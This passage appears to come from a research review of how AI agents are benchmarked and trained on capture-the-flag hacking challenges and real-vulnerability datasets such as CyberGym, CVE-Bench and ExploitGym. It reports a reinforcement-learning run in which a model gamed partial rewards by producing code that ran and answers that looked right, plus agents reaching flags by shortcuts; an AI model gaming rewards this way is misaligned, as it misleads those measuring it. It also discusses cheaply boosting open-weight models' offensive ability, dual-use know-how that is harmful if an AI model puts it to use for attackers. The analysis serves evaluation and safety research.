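In *CTFExplorer*, Rani, Milner and colleagues (2026) tried to restore one of the missing parts, choosing where to attack. They put 40 web challenges on one machine and didn't tell the agent which services were running or what was wrong with them. Gemini 3 Pro did best of six models, with 11 correct flags and 2 wrong ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro submitted 8 correct flags and no wrong ones. The other four submitted 5 to 7 correct flags each.

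The experiment is limited evidence about choosing targets, because the model hardly has to rank them. The researchers' scaffold scans the machine, puts every service it finds in a queue and sends agents to them in batches, with a fixed budget for each service. The model decides only how to attack a service and when to abandon it. The main results also don't include the same 40 challenges attempted one at a time, so we can't tell how much harder the crowded setting made them.

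Rani and colleagues also built two small scenarios, with five flags in total, in which breaking into a public service gives access to a hidden one. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro found two flags each, and the other models found one each. In *PACEbench*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) similarly found that seven models struggled with more complex scenarios and that none got past the defences. Most of these models are from 2025, so the results are better evidence of what CTF scores leave out than of what AI agents can do now.

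The best defence of CTF challenges is that the skills they require carry over to other work. Milner and colleagues found that in every category except web, exploitation mostly meant writing and running a script. The ability to read unfamiliar code and write a working script is useful almost anywhere. I think this argument is right, but it only supports using CTF scores to measure those skills, not the ability to plan an intrusion that takes several days.

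### What changes when a bug is guaranteed

A CTF player knows that the target has a flaw and that someone has found a way to exploit it, whereas a real attacker usually knows neither and has to decide which systems are worth attacking and how long to keep trying.

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance per day of finding the flaw in a program that has one. A CTF program is known to have a flaw, so after a day without success, the next day still offers a 50% chance. Outside a CTF, suppose only one program in ten has a flaw the agent could find. An attacker using the agent then has a 5% chance of success on the first day. If the first day turns up nothing, the probability that the program has such a flaw drops from 10% to 5.3% (0.05 / 0.95), so the second day offers only a 2.6% chance. A fresh program would offer 5% again, so the attacker should move on at a point where a CTF player should keep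 going.

CTF benchmarks can't reward an agent for giving up on a target. Every working challenge has a solution, so an agent that gives up on one scores zero for it, even if the same evidence would justify giving up outside the benchmark. This is also true of CTFExplorer, where all 40 services contain a flag.

The guarantee also makes false leads less common. Because someone designed the challenge, an odd detail is fairly likely to be a clue, whereas ordinary software is full of odd details that lead nowhere. The player also knows to look for a flag. Bouchari and colleagues describe an agent that found a way past a website's input filter, failed to use it, and then searched the site's logos and other images for the word "flag". Another agent confirmed that it could read other customers' orders, then tried addresses such as "/flag" before returning to the flaw it had already found. Searching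 for a flag in these ways makes some sense in a CTF but would be useless against a company.

Even when a flaw is guaranteed to exist, finding it can be the hardest part. In the same study, the agent's planner identified the right type of vulnerability in 23 of 30 challenges, and the agent solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other 7. Without the guarantee, the agent would also have to work out which targets were worth this effort.

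Underhill (2026), in *BSides 2026*, reports contrary findings from a study by Tarun Koyalwar. Koyalwar tested models on 54 web applications and found that the models often named the right attack but sent a malformed request or targeted the wrong machine. The two studies used different models and targets, so both findings may be correct for the failures each study observed.

Some real attackers, like CTF players, can be nearly certain that their target has a flaw. When a software maker announces a flaw, attackers know that systems running the old version have it, and Bouchari and colleagues cite a figure that attackers often start exploiting newly announced flaws within 15 minutes. CTF results are therefore more relevant to attacks on published flaws than to the search for new ones. *FrontierCyber*, by the AI evaluation company Irregular, describes a test of that search, in which nobody plants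 the vulnerabilities or tells the model where to look.

### How much depends on the scaffold and tools

An agent can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the model's hacking ability. The history of *InterCode-CTF* showed this for 2024 models, and studies of newer models have found the same.

*Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* reports results for ten models on all 200 challenges of NYU CTF Bench. Moving the agents from general-purpose Ubuntu to a version of Kali Linux with more than 100 security tools raised the solve rate by 9.5 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5 solved the most challenges, at 59%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 52%. Late-2025 models therefore had not solved all of the benchmark, though contamination makes it hard to judge how much they improved on GPT-4's 5%.

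Extra advice was less useful than extra tools. Automatically written prompts and tips for each category often lowered scores when the agent already had good tools. According to the study, its scores also partly reflect how well each model works with the scaffold and with its provider's programming interface. These differences in compatibility could account for some of the seven-point gap between the top two models.

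A model can have a tool and still use it incorrectly. *KaliBench* (2026) tests whether models can turn a request into the right command for a Kali Linux tool. When models had information about the tools, the gap between the best and worst models' total scores narrowed from 21.8 to 13.7 points, but the gap in exactly correct commands barely changed, from 28.8 to 28.3 points. Most errors were in building the command, especially its optional settings.

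The ranking of two scaffolds can reverse from one evaluation to another. *D-CIPHER* (2025) reports that its scaffold solved 19.0% of NYU CTF Bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against 13.5% for EnIGMA. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) treats these two results as directly comparable. But when Lee and colleagues ran both scaffolds with the same model, EnIGMA scored higher, with 12.22% to D-CIPHER's 10.56%. They used a slightly different set of challenges, three attempts and a limit of about $3 per attempt, and any of these could have affected the order.

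A CTF score can depend on the agent's budget and setup. Of 2,866 failed attempts in the logs, 45% ran out of money and 30% got stuck, for example because a script waited forever for a reply. The agent gave up in another 24%. An attempt that ran out of money might have succeeded with a larger budget, and a time limit may be enough to fix a stuck script.

Bouchari and colleagues compared scaffolds more systematically, on 30 web challenges that cover 14 types of vulnerability. The challenges have no official solutions, which reduces the risk of contamination, and the researchers solved all 30 by hand to see where agents went wrong. They built three versions of their agent. The simplest was a single model in a loop, the next added an evaluator that could reject a proposed command, and the last also had a planner. They ran each version three times per challenge and Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose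 coding agent, once.

| Model and scaffold | Solved at least once | Solved in all three runs | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, single agent | 9 of 30 | not reported | $1.43 |
| GPT-5, single agent | 19 of 30 | 12 | $0.90 |
| GPT-5 with evaluator | 19 of 30 | 14 | $0.64 |
| GPT-5 with planner and evaluator | 19 of 30 | 16 | $0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 19 of 30 | one run only | $1.26 |

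A better model more than doubled the number of challenges solved, while a more elaborate scaffold only made the same model cheaper to run and more consistent. This suggests that scaffolds matter less than they did for GPT-4o on InterCode-CTF, but 30 challenges are too few to support a broad conclusion.

The shared ceiling of 19 may be partly due to the test setup, although the researchers attribute it to fundamental limits in how language models reason about security. By their own analysis, three of the unsolved challenges required a web browser, which none of the agents had, and one required several simultaneous actions, which their scaffold couldn't perform. Each run also ended after 50 steps. Other failures, such as missing flaws in the logic of a business process, do look like problems with the models, but the models tested were from 2025.

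A low CTF score is poor evidence that a model can't hack, unless the testers have made a serious effort to get the best out of it. Koyalwar uses the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between what a model can do and what it does in a particular run. A benchmark score alone isn't enough to determine the size of that gap.

### Contests between people and AI-assisted teams

Live contests avoid some of these problems, because the challenges are new and the teams choose their own tools. The largest comparison so far is NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest that Hack The Box held in November 2025, with 36 challenges in nine areas. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, the analysis covers 958 human-only teams and 120 teams with AI agents, all of which attempted at least one challenge.

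The AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams. Among the top 5%, the ratio fell to 1.69. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

Teams that solved nothing raise the overall ratio a lot. Only 46% of the human-only teams solved at least one challenge, compared with about 73% of the AI-assisted ones. If the 3.2 compares average solves per team, leaving out the teams with no solves would reduce it to about 2 (3.2 × 46 / 73). A few unusually good or bad teams could change the figure for the top 5% considerably, because 5% of 120 is only six teams.

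The result for the best teams also favors humans less than it seems to, because there were 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-assisted ones. This gave humans about eight times as many chances to produce an exceptional team.

Hack The Box describes NeuroGrid as a controlled comparison, but teams chose whether to use AI, and those that did may have been more motivated or skilled to begin with. People also supervised the agents, so the results can't show what the agents would have done alone.

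The supervision may have mattered a lot. The best AI-assisted teams worked three to four times as fast as the best human-only teams, but IT Brief New Zealand reports that weaker AI-assisted teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. The advantage from AI was largest in areas such as secure coding and blockchain, and smallest in coding and reverse engineering.

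Hack The Box's 2026 contest had 93 registered agent accounts across 54 teams. Pogorelec reports that 17 of the top 25 teams had agents. Hack The Box doesn't claim that the agents caused the high placings, and strong teams may have been the first to adopt them. Agent accounts made up 2.7% of all accounts and submitted 4.2% of the flags.

Contests are also getting faster. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that the median solve came 26.1 hours into the 2024 contest and 13.8 hours into the 2026 one, though the company cautions that the number and mix of challenges changed. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, 2026) found a similar shift in six years of data from an educational platform, with faster solves and more tightly bunched scores since 2023.

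Contestants' use of AI makes human results a less reliable baseline. Cybench's first-solve times date from when AI help was less useful, but a benchmark using times from a 2026 contest might partly compare AI agents with other AI agents.

### What the scores are still good for

CTF benchmarks remain a cheap way to compare models on component skills, such as recognising a familiar flaw or writing a script to exploit it. In the ten-model study, Gemini 3 Flash cost about $0.05 per solved challenge. At that price, researchers can repeat each test many times and find out whether a change in score came from a new tool or a new model.

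Lee and colleagues recommend live contests as the main measure and fixed benchmarks as a secondary one. This makes sense for estimating how well an agent handles unfamiliar challenges. But a live contest ends after a couple of days, and the researchers couldn't repeat their runs often enough to calculate reliable margins of error. Testers also can't enter a newer model in a past contest under the same conditions. Fixed benchmarks let them compare older and newer models, if they keep the setup the same and check how the agents got their flags.

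## CTF challenges as training data

Researchers also use CTF challenges to make models better at hacking, mainly in three ways. A model can imitate attempts that captured a flag, or imitate simulated attempts in which a second model makes up the computer's replies. It can also learn by reinforcement, making its own attempts and earning a reward for a correct flag. In each case, researchers can grade attempts mostly by checking the flag, so people don't have to read thousands of them to decide which ones the model should learn from.

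### Rebuilding old challenges automatically

Training takes far more working challenges than a benchmark does. For *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), Zhuo, Wang and colleagues collected 658 challenges from pwn.college's archive, covering 50 contests between 2011 and 2025. The archive has the files and brief notes on reproducing each challenge, but someone still has to set up a container to run it in, which can take an experienced person up to an hour.

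The team, from Monash University and Amazon, used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, for this job. Their program, CTF-Forge, first checks whether a challenge needs a server. The model then writes the setup files, which specify the packages to install, the files to copy and the network port to open. It also writes a file that describes the challenge and how to check its flag. This takes 0.5 seconds per challenge on average, or about five and a half minutes for the whole collection.

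The researchers ran CTF-Forge three times on all 658 challenges, and 650 passed the automated checks every time. Passing means that the container starts and any service in it answers on the expected port, not that the challenge can be solved. The researchers tested only 10% of the challenges by hand, whereas Cybench has a solution script for every task. Looser checks are more tolerable in training than in testing, though. A broken challenge lowers every model's score on a benchmark, but in a training set it mostly wastes computing time, because failed attempts don't become examples.

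### From attempts to training examples

DeepSeek-V3 and another open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder, acted as teachers. Each made six attempts at every challenge, with up to 40 rounds per attempt. (The researchers avoided OpenAI's and Anthropic's models because of restrictions on using their output to train other models.)

They then applied rejection sampling, which here meant collecting many attempts, discarding those that didn't capture the flag, and fine-tuning a model on the rest. The teachers produced 1,006 successful trajectories, about one for every eight attempts, covering 274 of the 658 challenges.

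Zhuo and colleagues kept at most two of these trajectories per challenge so that the student model wouldn't train mostly on easy material. Without that limit, a challenge the teachers solved in all twelve attempts would have supplied twelve times as many examples as one they solved only once. The researchers also dropped duplicates and trajectories longer than 32,768 tokens, which left 486.

To get more successes on hard challenges, the researchers gave the teacher models hints. They downloaded 8,361 writeups from CTFtime and matched 252 of them to 150 of the challenges. A teacher saw a writeup with the flag blanked out and instructions to use it only as inspiration. After the attempt, the researchers deleted the writeup from the trajectory, since the student model wouldn't have one during a test. Two of the researchers also read a fifth of the trajectories to check that the agent's reasoning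 didn't repeat the writeup. In a comparison of six models, the average number of solved challenges rose from 168 without writeups to 217 with them, a large increase given that only 150 challenges had a writeup.

Deleting the text may not remove its influence. A teacher that has read the solution can go straight to the right attack, so the student sees what looks like a lucky guess instead of an investigation and might learn to guess. The comparison of 168 with 217 can't rule this out, because it measures what models solved with a hint, not what a student learned from the results.

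CTF-Forge also varies the environment between attempts. It changes port numbers, file locations, timestamps and installed packages, adds code that does nothing, and generates a new flag where the challenge allows it. After four attempts per challenge, Qwen3-Coder had solved 211 challenges in varied environments and 169 in fixed ones. For DeepSeek-V3 the figures were 217 and 156.

Zhuo and colleagues attribute this partly to less overfitting, meaning less reliance on accidental details of one environment. That might well help a student, but it's an odd explanation for the teachers, whose weights didn't change during these attempts. The researchers also point out, more convincingly, that some of the automatically written setups were faulty, so building a fresh one gave the teacher another chance at a working challenge.

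### Training without the challenges

Many old challenges no longer run anywhere, but their writeups survive. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, uses these writeups instead of working challenges. The team collected 6,188 writeups of 4,610 challenges from 543 contests, leaving out the contests behind its test benchmarks.

One copy of DeepSeek-V3 plays the contestant and sees only what a human player would have seen. A second copy plays the terminal. It is given the writeup and the flag, and it responds to each command with plausible output. Suppose the challenge is the small RSA problem from earlier and the contestant writes code to factor 3233. The terminal model returns 53 and 61, which it gets from the writeup rather than by running the code. If the contestant tries a method that isn't in the writeup, the terminal model has to invent the output, which may be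 wrong.

When the contestant goes badly astray, the terminal model can give a short hint. The researchers found that without these hints they would have collected far fewer successful trajectories. They kept a trajectory only if it reached the right flag, followed the expected format and was judged by another language model to agree with the writeup. Three simulated attempts per writeup produced 9,464 trajectories after this filtering.

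### How much the models improved

Both projects fine-tuned versions of Qwen3, an open-weight model, and tested them on the same 323 tasks. The table shows the share of tasks the 32-billion-parameter version solved in a single attempt, with one of its teacher models for comparison.

| Model | InterCode-CTF (91 tasks) | NYU CTF Bench (192) | Cybench (40) | All 323 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 65.9% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 22.0% |
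| After CTF-Dojo | 83.5% | 10.4% | 17.5% | 31.9% |
| After Cyber-Zero | 82.4% | 13.5% | 17.5% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (teacher) | 82.5% | 6.2% | 27.5% | 30.3% |

By these percentages, the model solved about 32 more tasks after training on CTF-Dojo. Half of them are high-school problems from InterCode-CTF. A student model can beat its teacher overall because rejection sampling removes the teacher's failed attempts from the training data. On Cybench's professional-level challenges, however, this model improved from two solved tasks to seven, still well short of its teacher's eleven.

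Models trained on CTF-Dojo did almost as well as those trained on Cyber-Zero, with about a twentieth as many trajectories. Output from a real computer may be more useful per example. Most of Cyber-Zero's benefit may also have come from its first few thousand trajectories, in which case the twenty-to-one ratio means little. The variety of challenges did matter, at least for Cyber-Zero. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on a tenth of the challenges solved 58.2% of InterCode-CTF, slightly less than before training, while one trained on all of them solved 73.6%.

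The reported gains differ between versions of each paper. CTF-Dojo's best gain is 9.9 points in the current version but 11.6 in the abstract of *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The final score is 31.9% in both. Cyber-Zero's gain is 11.4 points in the current version and 13.1 in the conference version. Both gains differ by 1.7 points and both projects started from the same model, so the researchers probably revised the model's untrained score from 20.3% to 22.0%.

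A more serious question is whether the training challenges overlap with the tests. Zhuo and colleagues removed three challenges that also appeared in their test benchmarks, but their training list still includes 18 from CSAW's 2017, 2020 and 2021 contests. The teachers solved about half of these 18. NYU CTF Bench takes tasks from all three years but uses only some of CSAW's challenges, so there may be no overlap. However, the trained model solved only about eleven more NYU tasks than the untrained one, so even a few shared challenges would matter.

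Some of the improvement probably has little to do with hacking. Zhuo and colleagues tested SWE-agent-LM, a family of models that other researchers had trained on software engineering. The smaller version solved no CTF challenges because it failed to follow the scaffold's instructions. After training on Cyber-Zero's trajectories, it solved 16.7%, so it must have learned at least to issue commands in the form the scaffold accepts. Both projects also wrote their training trajectories for nearly the same scaffold they used in the tests, so the gains could be smaller in a different one.

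### Reinforcement learning on cryptographic challenges

Imitation needs a teacher that can already solve the challenge. In reinforcement learning, the model can in principle find solutions that no teacher has shown it. Muzsai and colleagues tried this with their Random-Crypto generator and a small Llama model. Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares eight attempts at the same challenge. In its usual form, it gives attempt *i* with reward *rᵢ* an advantage of

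*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the eight rewards) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

The algorithm then makes the steps in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the steps in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight attempts captures the flag for a reward of 1 and the other seven get 0, its advantage is about 2.6 and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.4. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing.

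A model with a 10% chance of solving a challenge usually succeeds at least once in a group of eight attempts. The probability of at least one success falls to 8% if the model's chance per attempt is 1%, and to 0.8% if it is 0.1%. Hard challenges therefore teach the model almost nothing, though they use nearly as much computing as easy ones.

Muzsai and colleagues added small extra rewards for tidy answers and working code to help with this, but the rewards backfired on hard challenges. A failed attempt could earn up to 0.8 by requesting a tool properly, running code without an error and formatting its answer. When no attempt found the flag, only these rewards distinguished one attempt from another, so the model learned to produce code that ran and answers that looked right. The researchers went back to training on easy challenges only and penalised the model for inventing an answer before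 its code had run.

The share of attempts that captured the flag rose slowly throughout training, from 10% to 30% in about 250 steps. The share with code that ran without errors rose from 39% to 56%, mostly in the first 30 steps, and the share of correctly formatted answers rose from about 40% to nearly 80% within 50 steps. So the model learned the conventions early and kept getting better at solving the problems afterwards.

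After training without hints, the model solved 88% of test challenges at least once in eight attempts. Its score before training is less clear. The study's introduction gives 35%, but its results table implies 10%, which is the untrained model's score on all 50 test challenges. The researchers describe the trained model's results as coming from the easy subset, so 35% may be the untrained model's score on that subset. If so, 35% is the right baseline, and the rise to 88% would still be very large for a model this small.

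The improvement carried over to other tests only weakly. After training without hints, the model scored 8% on 120 picoCTF challenges, one percentage point more than before. Versions trained with hints some or all of the time reached 18%. The test was harsh because 95 of the 120 challenges came with files that the agent couldn't handle efficiently, but all the versions had the same limitation.

Muzsai and colleagues also report a gain from 4% to 19% on a multiple-choice cryptography test for the version trained first with hints and then without. This is weak evidence of transfer. Each question had at most eight options, so random guessing would find the right one within eight attempts about 66% of the time. A score of 19% suggests that the model usually failed to give an acceptable answer at all.

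Other groups have used similar methods. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, Pentest-R1 and CyberRL both applied GRPO to CTF challenges, while Cipher fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 300 Hack The Box writeups.

### Whether the flag is enough

Flags are easy to check and unambiguous, and CTF-Dojo's results show that a model can improve by training on trajectories selected only for reaching the flag. But an agent gets the same credit whether it finds a bug, stumbles on an exposed file or remembers the answer. Milner and colleagues point out that nobody examines how the agent reached the flag before a CTF-Dojo trajectory becomes training data. If CTF-Dojo's flags lacked support as often as those in their own study (16.2%), nearly 80 of its 486 trajectories would teach the model something other than hacking.

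A shortcut does more harm in training than in testing. It inflates a test score once, but a model that trains on it may try it in every later challenge. Cyber-Zero's comparison with the writeup should catch some of these cases, but it will also reject valid solutions that the person who wrote the writeup didn't think of.

The other difficulty is that a challenge nobody solves contributes nothing. In CTF-Dojo this was the fate of 384 challenges out of 658, and they weren't spread evenly:

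| Category | Challenges | Solved by a teacher | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 228 | 141 | 62% |
| Forensics | 38 | 17 | 45% |
| Reverse engineering | 123 | 52 | 42% |
| Miscellaneous | 85 | 36 | 42% |
| Web | 21 | 8 | 38% |
| Binary exploitation | 163 | 20 | 12% |

Binary exploitation makes up a quarter of the collection but only 7% of the challenges that the student could learn from, while cryptography's share rises from 35% to 51%. The student therefore trains mostly on what its teachers were already good at. Capping the number of trajectories per challenge can't correct this, because it limits the easy material without adding any hard material.

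Repeating the process might help, because a trained student may solve a few challenges that its teachers couldn't, and those trajectories could go into the next round of training. Writeups also help where they exist. Without repeated rounds or writeups, training on flags mainly makes a model more reliable at things it or its teacher can already do some of the time. It's a poor way to teach a skill that neither has, and it works less well as tasks get longer and successes rarer.

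### How far an attacker can improve a model for $36

Anyone can apply these methods to a model whose weights are public. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, by Boyi Wei, Benedikt Stroebl and colleagues, estimates what a poorly funded attacker could achieve. The hypothetical attacker rents one H100 AI chip for eight hours, for a total of less than $36, and uses Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model from 2024. The attacker can check whether a flag is correct but has no stronger model or outside advice.

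The researchers looked at five ways to spend the money:

- make more attempts at each task;
- allow more rounds in each attempt;
- have the model rewrite the task prompt after each failure;
- fine-tune the model on its own successes at practice tasks;
- have the model redesign the scaffold's workflow.

The unmodified agent solved 58% of 36 InterCode-CTF test tasks in one attempt. Within the budget, the best of these methods, rewriting the prompt, improved on that by more than 40%, to above 81%. The higher score allowed several attempts, so a good part of the gain comes from retrying rather than from a more skilful agent.

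Whether this matters depends on the target. An attacker who has a copy of a program can try again as often as the budget allows. A login page may lock the account after a few failures, and then only the first attempt counts. An attacker facing such a target has to prepare by fine-tuning the model or improving its workflow, and the study found that both tend to need more computing.

Fine-tuning worked with little data, however. The model made one attempt at each of 54 practice tasks and succeeded at 33. After five passes over the records of those 33 successes, it did better on the test tasks, whether it had one attempt or several. After ten passes, it did better still on its first attempt at the practice tasks, but its attempts had become so alike that retrying helped less.

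The experiment used high-school challenges, and a 40% improvement on 36 tasks amounts to about eight more solved. The agent also started with many successes to fine-tune on, and it would have none on tasks it never solves. The percentage may therefore not apply to harder tasks, where an attacker would have fewer successes to train on.

Even so, the experiment is a good reason not to treat a fixed model's score as a measure of what an attacker could do with that model. Wei and colleagues review seven earlier evaluations, none of which tried prompt rewriting, fine-tuning on the model's own successes or workflow redesign. They recommend that testers at least keep raising the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops improving, and show that it has. They add that a regulator might need to know what a fine-tuned version of a model can do, since SB 1047, a California bill that the governor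 vetoed, would have covered versions fine-tuned within a set amount of computing.

OpenAI has run a more demanding test of this kind on its own models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained its open-weight model, gpt-oss, to solve CTF challenges as well as possible before deciding whether to release it. The trained model still performed worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company rated below its "High" level of cyber risk, and this contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. However, the test's reliability depends on the quality of that training, and attackers can keep trying with better data and methods for years after a release.

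The OpenAI experiment doesn't show whether the company trains its commercial models on CTF challenges. Knowing this would help in interpreting the models' benchmark scores, since a model that has practised on thousands of CTFs may do better on CTFs than on other security work.

### Whether to release the training sets

Amazon's researchers publicly released the code for both of their projects. The main argument for releasing it is that defenders need capable hacking agents to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes this argument, and says this line of work has begun to ease the shortage of training data for long tasks. Public training sets also let outsiders repeat the kind of test that OpenAI ran, instead of relying on a developer's claims about what its model could become.

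The argument against openness is that attackers can use the same material. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge this in both papers, and say that Cyber-Zero adds to the concern because it removes the need for working challenges. They conclude that openness combined with safeguards strengthens security overall, but they don't name specific safeguards in their statements.

The case for caution about a release depends largely on how much it helps people who couldn't have managed without it. CTF-Dojo probably gives such people little help. The challenges, the writeups and both teacher models were already public, and a person with the equipment and skill to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model could likely produce a similar set of trajectories. The case for caution is stronger for trained weights than for training sets, because people who couldn't train a model themselves can still use one. It's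 also stronger for training sets that contain rare expertise than for ones that anyone could assemble from old contests.

Releasing a training set of old challenges also creates a problem for testers. Later models may well have been trained on it, which makes benchmarks that draw on the same contests less trustworthy unless developers disclose their training data.

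## Datasets built from single real vulnerabilities

To test models on real software and still score them automatically, researchers use vulnerabilities that developers have already found and fixed. They compile these into single-bug datasets, in which each task concerns one vulnerability in one program.

Much of the material for such a task is public. Most known vulnerabilities are listed in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a catalogue that describes each flaw and the software it affects. If the software is open source, anyone can download the vulnerable version and find the change that fixed it. Sometimes an input that makes the program crash has also been published. Given the vulnerable version, the fix and the crashing input, a computer can build a task and check that it works, much as CTF-Forge rebuilt old challenges.

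### CyberGym

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 tasks built this way from 188 open-source projects. The vulnerabilities come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that has been fuzzing open-source programs since 2016 and has found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities. OSS-Fuzz relies on sanitizers, which are checks added to a program when it is compiled. A sanitizer stops the program with an error report when the program does something like reading memory it shouldn't. Without a sanitizer, the program might keep running and the bug might go unnoticed.

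OSS-Fuzz saves the input that caused each crash and keeps retesting it on the project's latest code. When the crash disappears, one of the last day's changes must have fixed the bug. Wang and colleagues found that change by binary search. They tested the version halfway through the day's changes, discarded the half that couldn't contain the fix, and repeated this until one change was left, which takes four tests for 16 changes.

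The researchers now had the code from just before and just after the fix. GPT-4.1 turned the developers' note about the change into a short description of the bug. They dropped bugs with uninformative notes, reran the crashing inputs on both versions, and removed near-duplicates.

An agent can receive four levels of information:

- Level 0: the old code only.
- Level 1: the old code and the description of the bug. This is the standard task.
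- Level 2: also the error report from the original crash, which shows where in the code it happened.
- Level 3: also the fix and the repaired code. Real attackers are in this position when they study a new fix in order to attack systems that haven't installed it.

At every level, the agent has to write an input that triggers the bug. The median project has about 387,000 lines of code, so even finding the relevant code can be hard. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of the tasks at level 0 and 9.4% at level 1, and did better at the higher levels.

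To score an attempt, a program runs the agent's input on both versions, with sanitizers on:

| Old version | Repaired version | Success? | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Doesn't crash | Yes | The input triggers the bug that the fix removed |
| Crashes | Crashes | No | The input triggers another bug, or the fix was incomplete |
| Doesn't crash | Crashes | No | The input triggers a bug that only the repaired version exposes |
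| Doesn't crash | Doesn't crash | No | The input triggers nothing the sanitizer can detect |

Without the test on the repaired version, an agent could pass by finding any easy crash. But the test also excludes some real discoveries. The agents produced 759 inputs that crashed a repaired version. Wang and colleagues investigated these and found nine previously unreported vulnerabilities and 18 incomplete fixes.

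The check can also accept an input that triggers the wrong bug. If a fix makes the program reject a malformed file early, a file whose later contents trigger a different bug would also stop crashing the program, and so would pass.

The best score in the original 2025 study was 22.0%, by GPT-5 on a subset of 300 tasks, and models have improved a lot since. When Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) built *ExploitGym*, a newer benchmark, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write crashing inputs for bugs that lacked them, citing the model's strong performance on CyberGym.

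Contamination is harder to rule out than the original study suggests. Wang and colleagues compared bugs disclosed before and after each model's training data ended, and found no statistically significant difference for any of four models. But the study was too small to exclude a moderate effect. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 9.7% of the older bugs and 5.6% (8 of 142) of the newer ones. Every bug in the set was public by April 2025, so newer models may have seen all of them.

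Because much of the construction is automatic, similar datasets can be built quickly. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) contains 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects, prepared with an automated pipeline. Agents have to find each bug, write an input that triggers it and repair the code.

### From crashes to attacks and repairs

A crash shows that a bug exists, but an attacker usually wants to steal data or take control of the machine. Three other benchmarks test for these outcomes more directly: *ExploitGym*, *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) and *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025). Some of the BountyBench team also worked on Cybench.

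| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | How a program checks it | Size | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce a described bug | The input crashes the old version but not the repaired one | 1,507 bugs | 22.0% (GPT-5, 2025) |
| CVE-Bench | Attack a web application | The attack achieves one of eight set goals | 40 bugs | 90% (GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026) |
| BountyBench | Find, exploit or repair a bug | The exploit works before the repair and fails after it | 40 bugs, 120 tasks | Find 12.5%, exploit 67.5%, repair 90% (various agents, 2025) |
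| ExploitGym | Turn a crash into control of the program or system | The agent captures a flag, and an AI judge confirms which bug it used | 898 bugs | 17.5% (Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026) |

The percentages aren't comparable across rows, because the tasks and the number of attempts differ.

The two sets of 40 are small because web applications take a lot of manual work. The applications need databases, user accounts and realistic data, and the public record rarely includes a working attack. Zhu and colleagues spent 5 to 24 hours on each bug. At that rate, a set the size of CyberGym would take one person roughly 4 to 18 years of full-time work.

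CVE-Bench covers vulnerabilities rated "critical". Its eight goals include reading a secret database table, logging in as the administrator and making the site stop responding. Agents are given either a description of the flaw or only the site's address and the list of goals. Any route to a goal counts. In a payroll application, for example, an agent that had been told about a flaw on one page broke in through an easier flaw in the login form.

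Scores on CVE-Bench have risen sharply. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists the best original result as 12.5%, from five attempts with a description, though Zhu and colleagues give both 13% and 25% for that setting. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, its published report on the model, gives a score of 90%, but the test appears to have covered only 34 of the 40 tasks. It also used the first version of the benchmark. Auditors later found problems with how that version judged success, so some of the 90% may reflect lenient scoring, and the maintainers have since released corrected versions. Even so, the first version is now of little use for comparing the strongest models.

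BountyBench uses flaws for which companies paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. One flaw let customers of a software platform delete other customers' projects. A sanitizer would not detect this, because the program runs normally. The researchers therefore wrote an attack that deletes another customer's project and a repair that adds the missing permission check. As in CyberGym, the attack should work before the repair and fail afterwards.

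An agent's repair is accepted only if the researchers' attack fails on the repaired application and the application still passes tests of its normal functions. Without those tests, an agent could pass by removing the delete button. The tests can't cover everything, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so an accepted repair may still break something else.

OpenAI's Codex coding agent, running o3, found a flaw in 12.5% of BountyBench's tasks, exploited a described flaw in 47.5% and repaired one in 90%. These are 2025 results with up to three attempts, and 2026 models would probably do better. GPT-4.1 showed a similar gap on CyberGym, where a description of the bug nearly tripled its success rate, so a benchmark that supplies the description leaves out much of the difficulty.

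### ExploitGym and the gap between a flag and a success

ExploitGym gives the agent a crashing input, the end point of CyberGym's standard task, and the agent must turn it into an attack that runs code with privileges it shouldn't have. The 898 bugs come from ordinary programs, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and the Linux kernel. The agent can reach a newly generated flag only if its attack succeeds.

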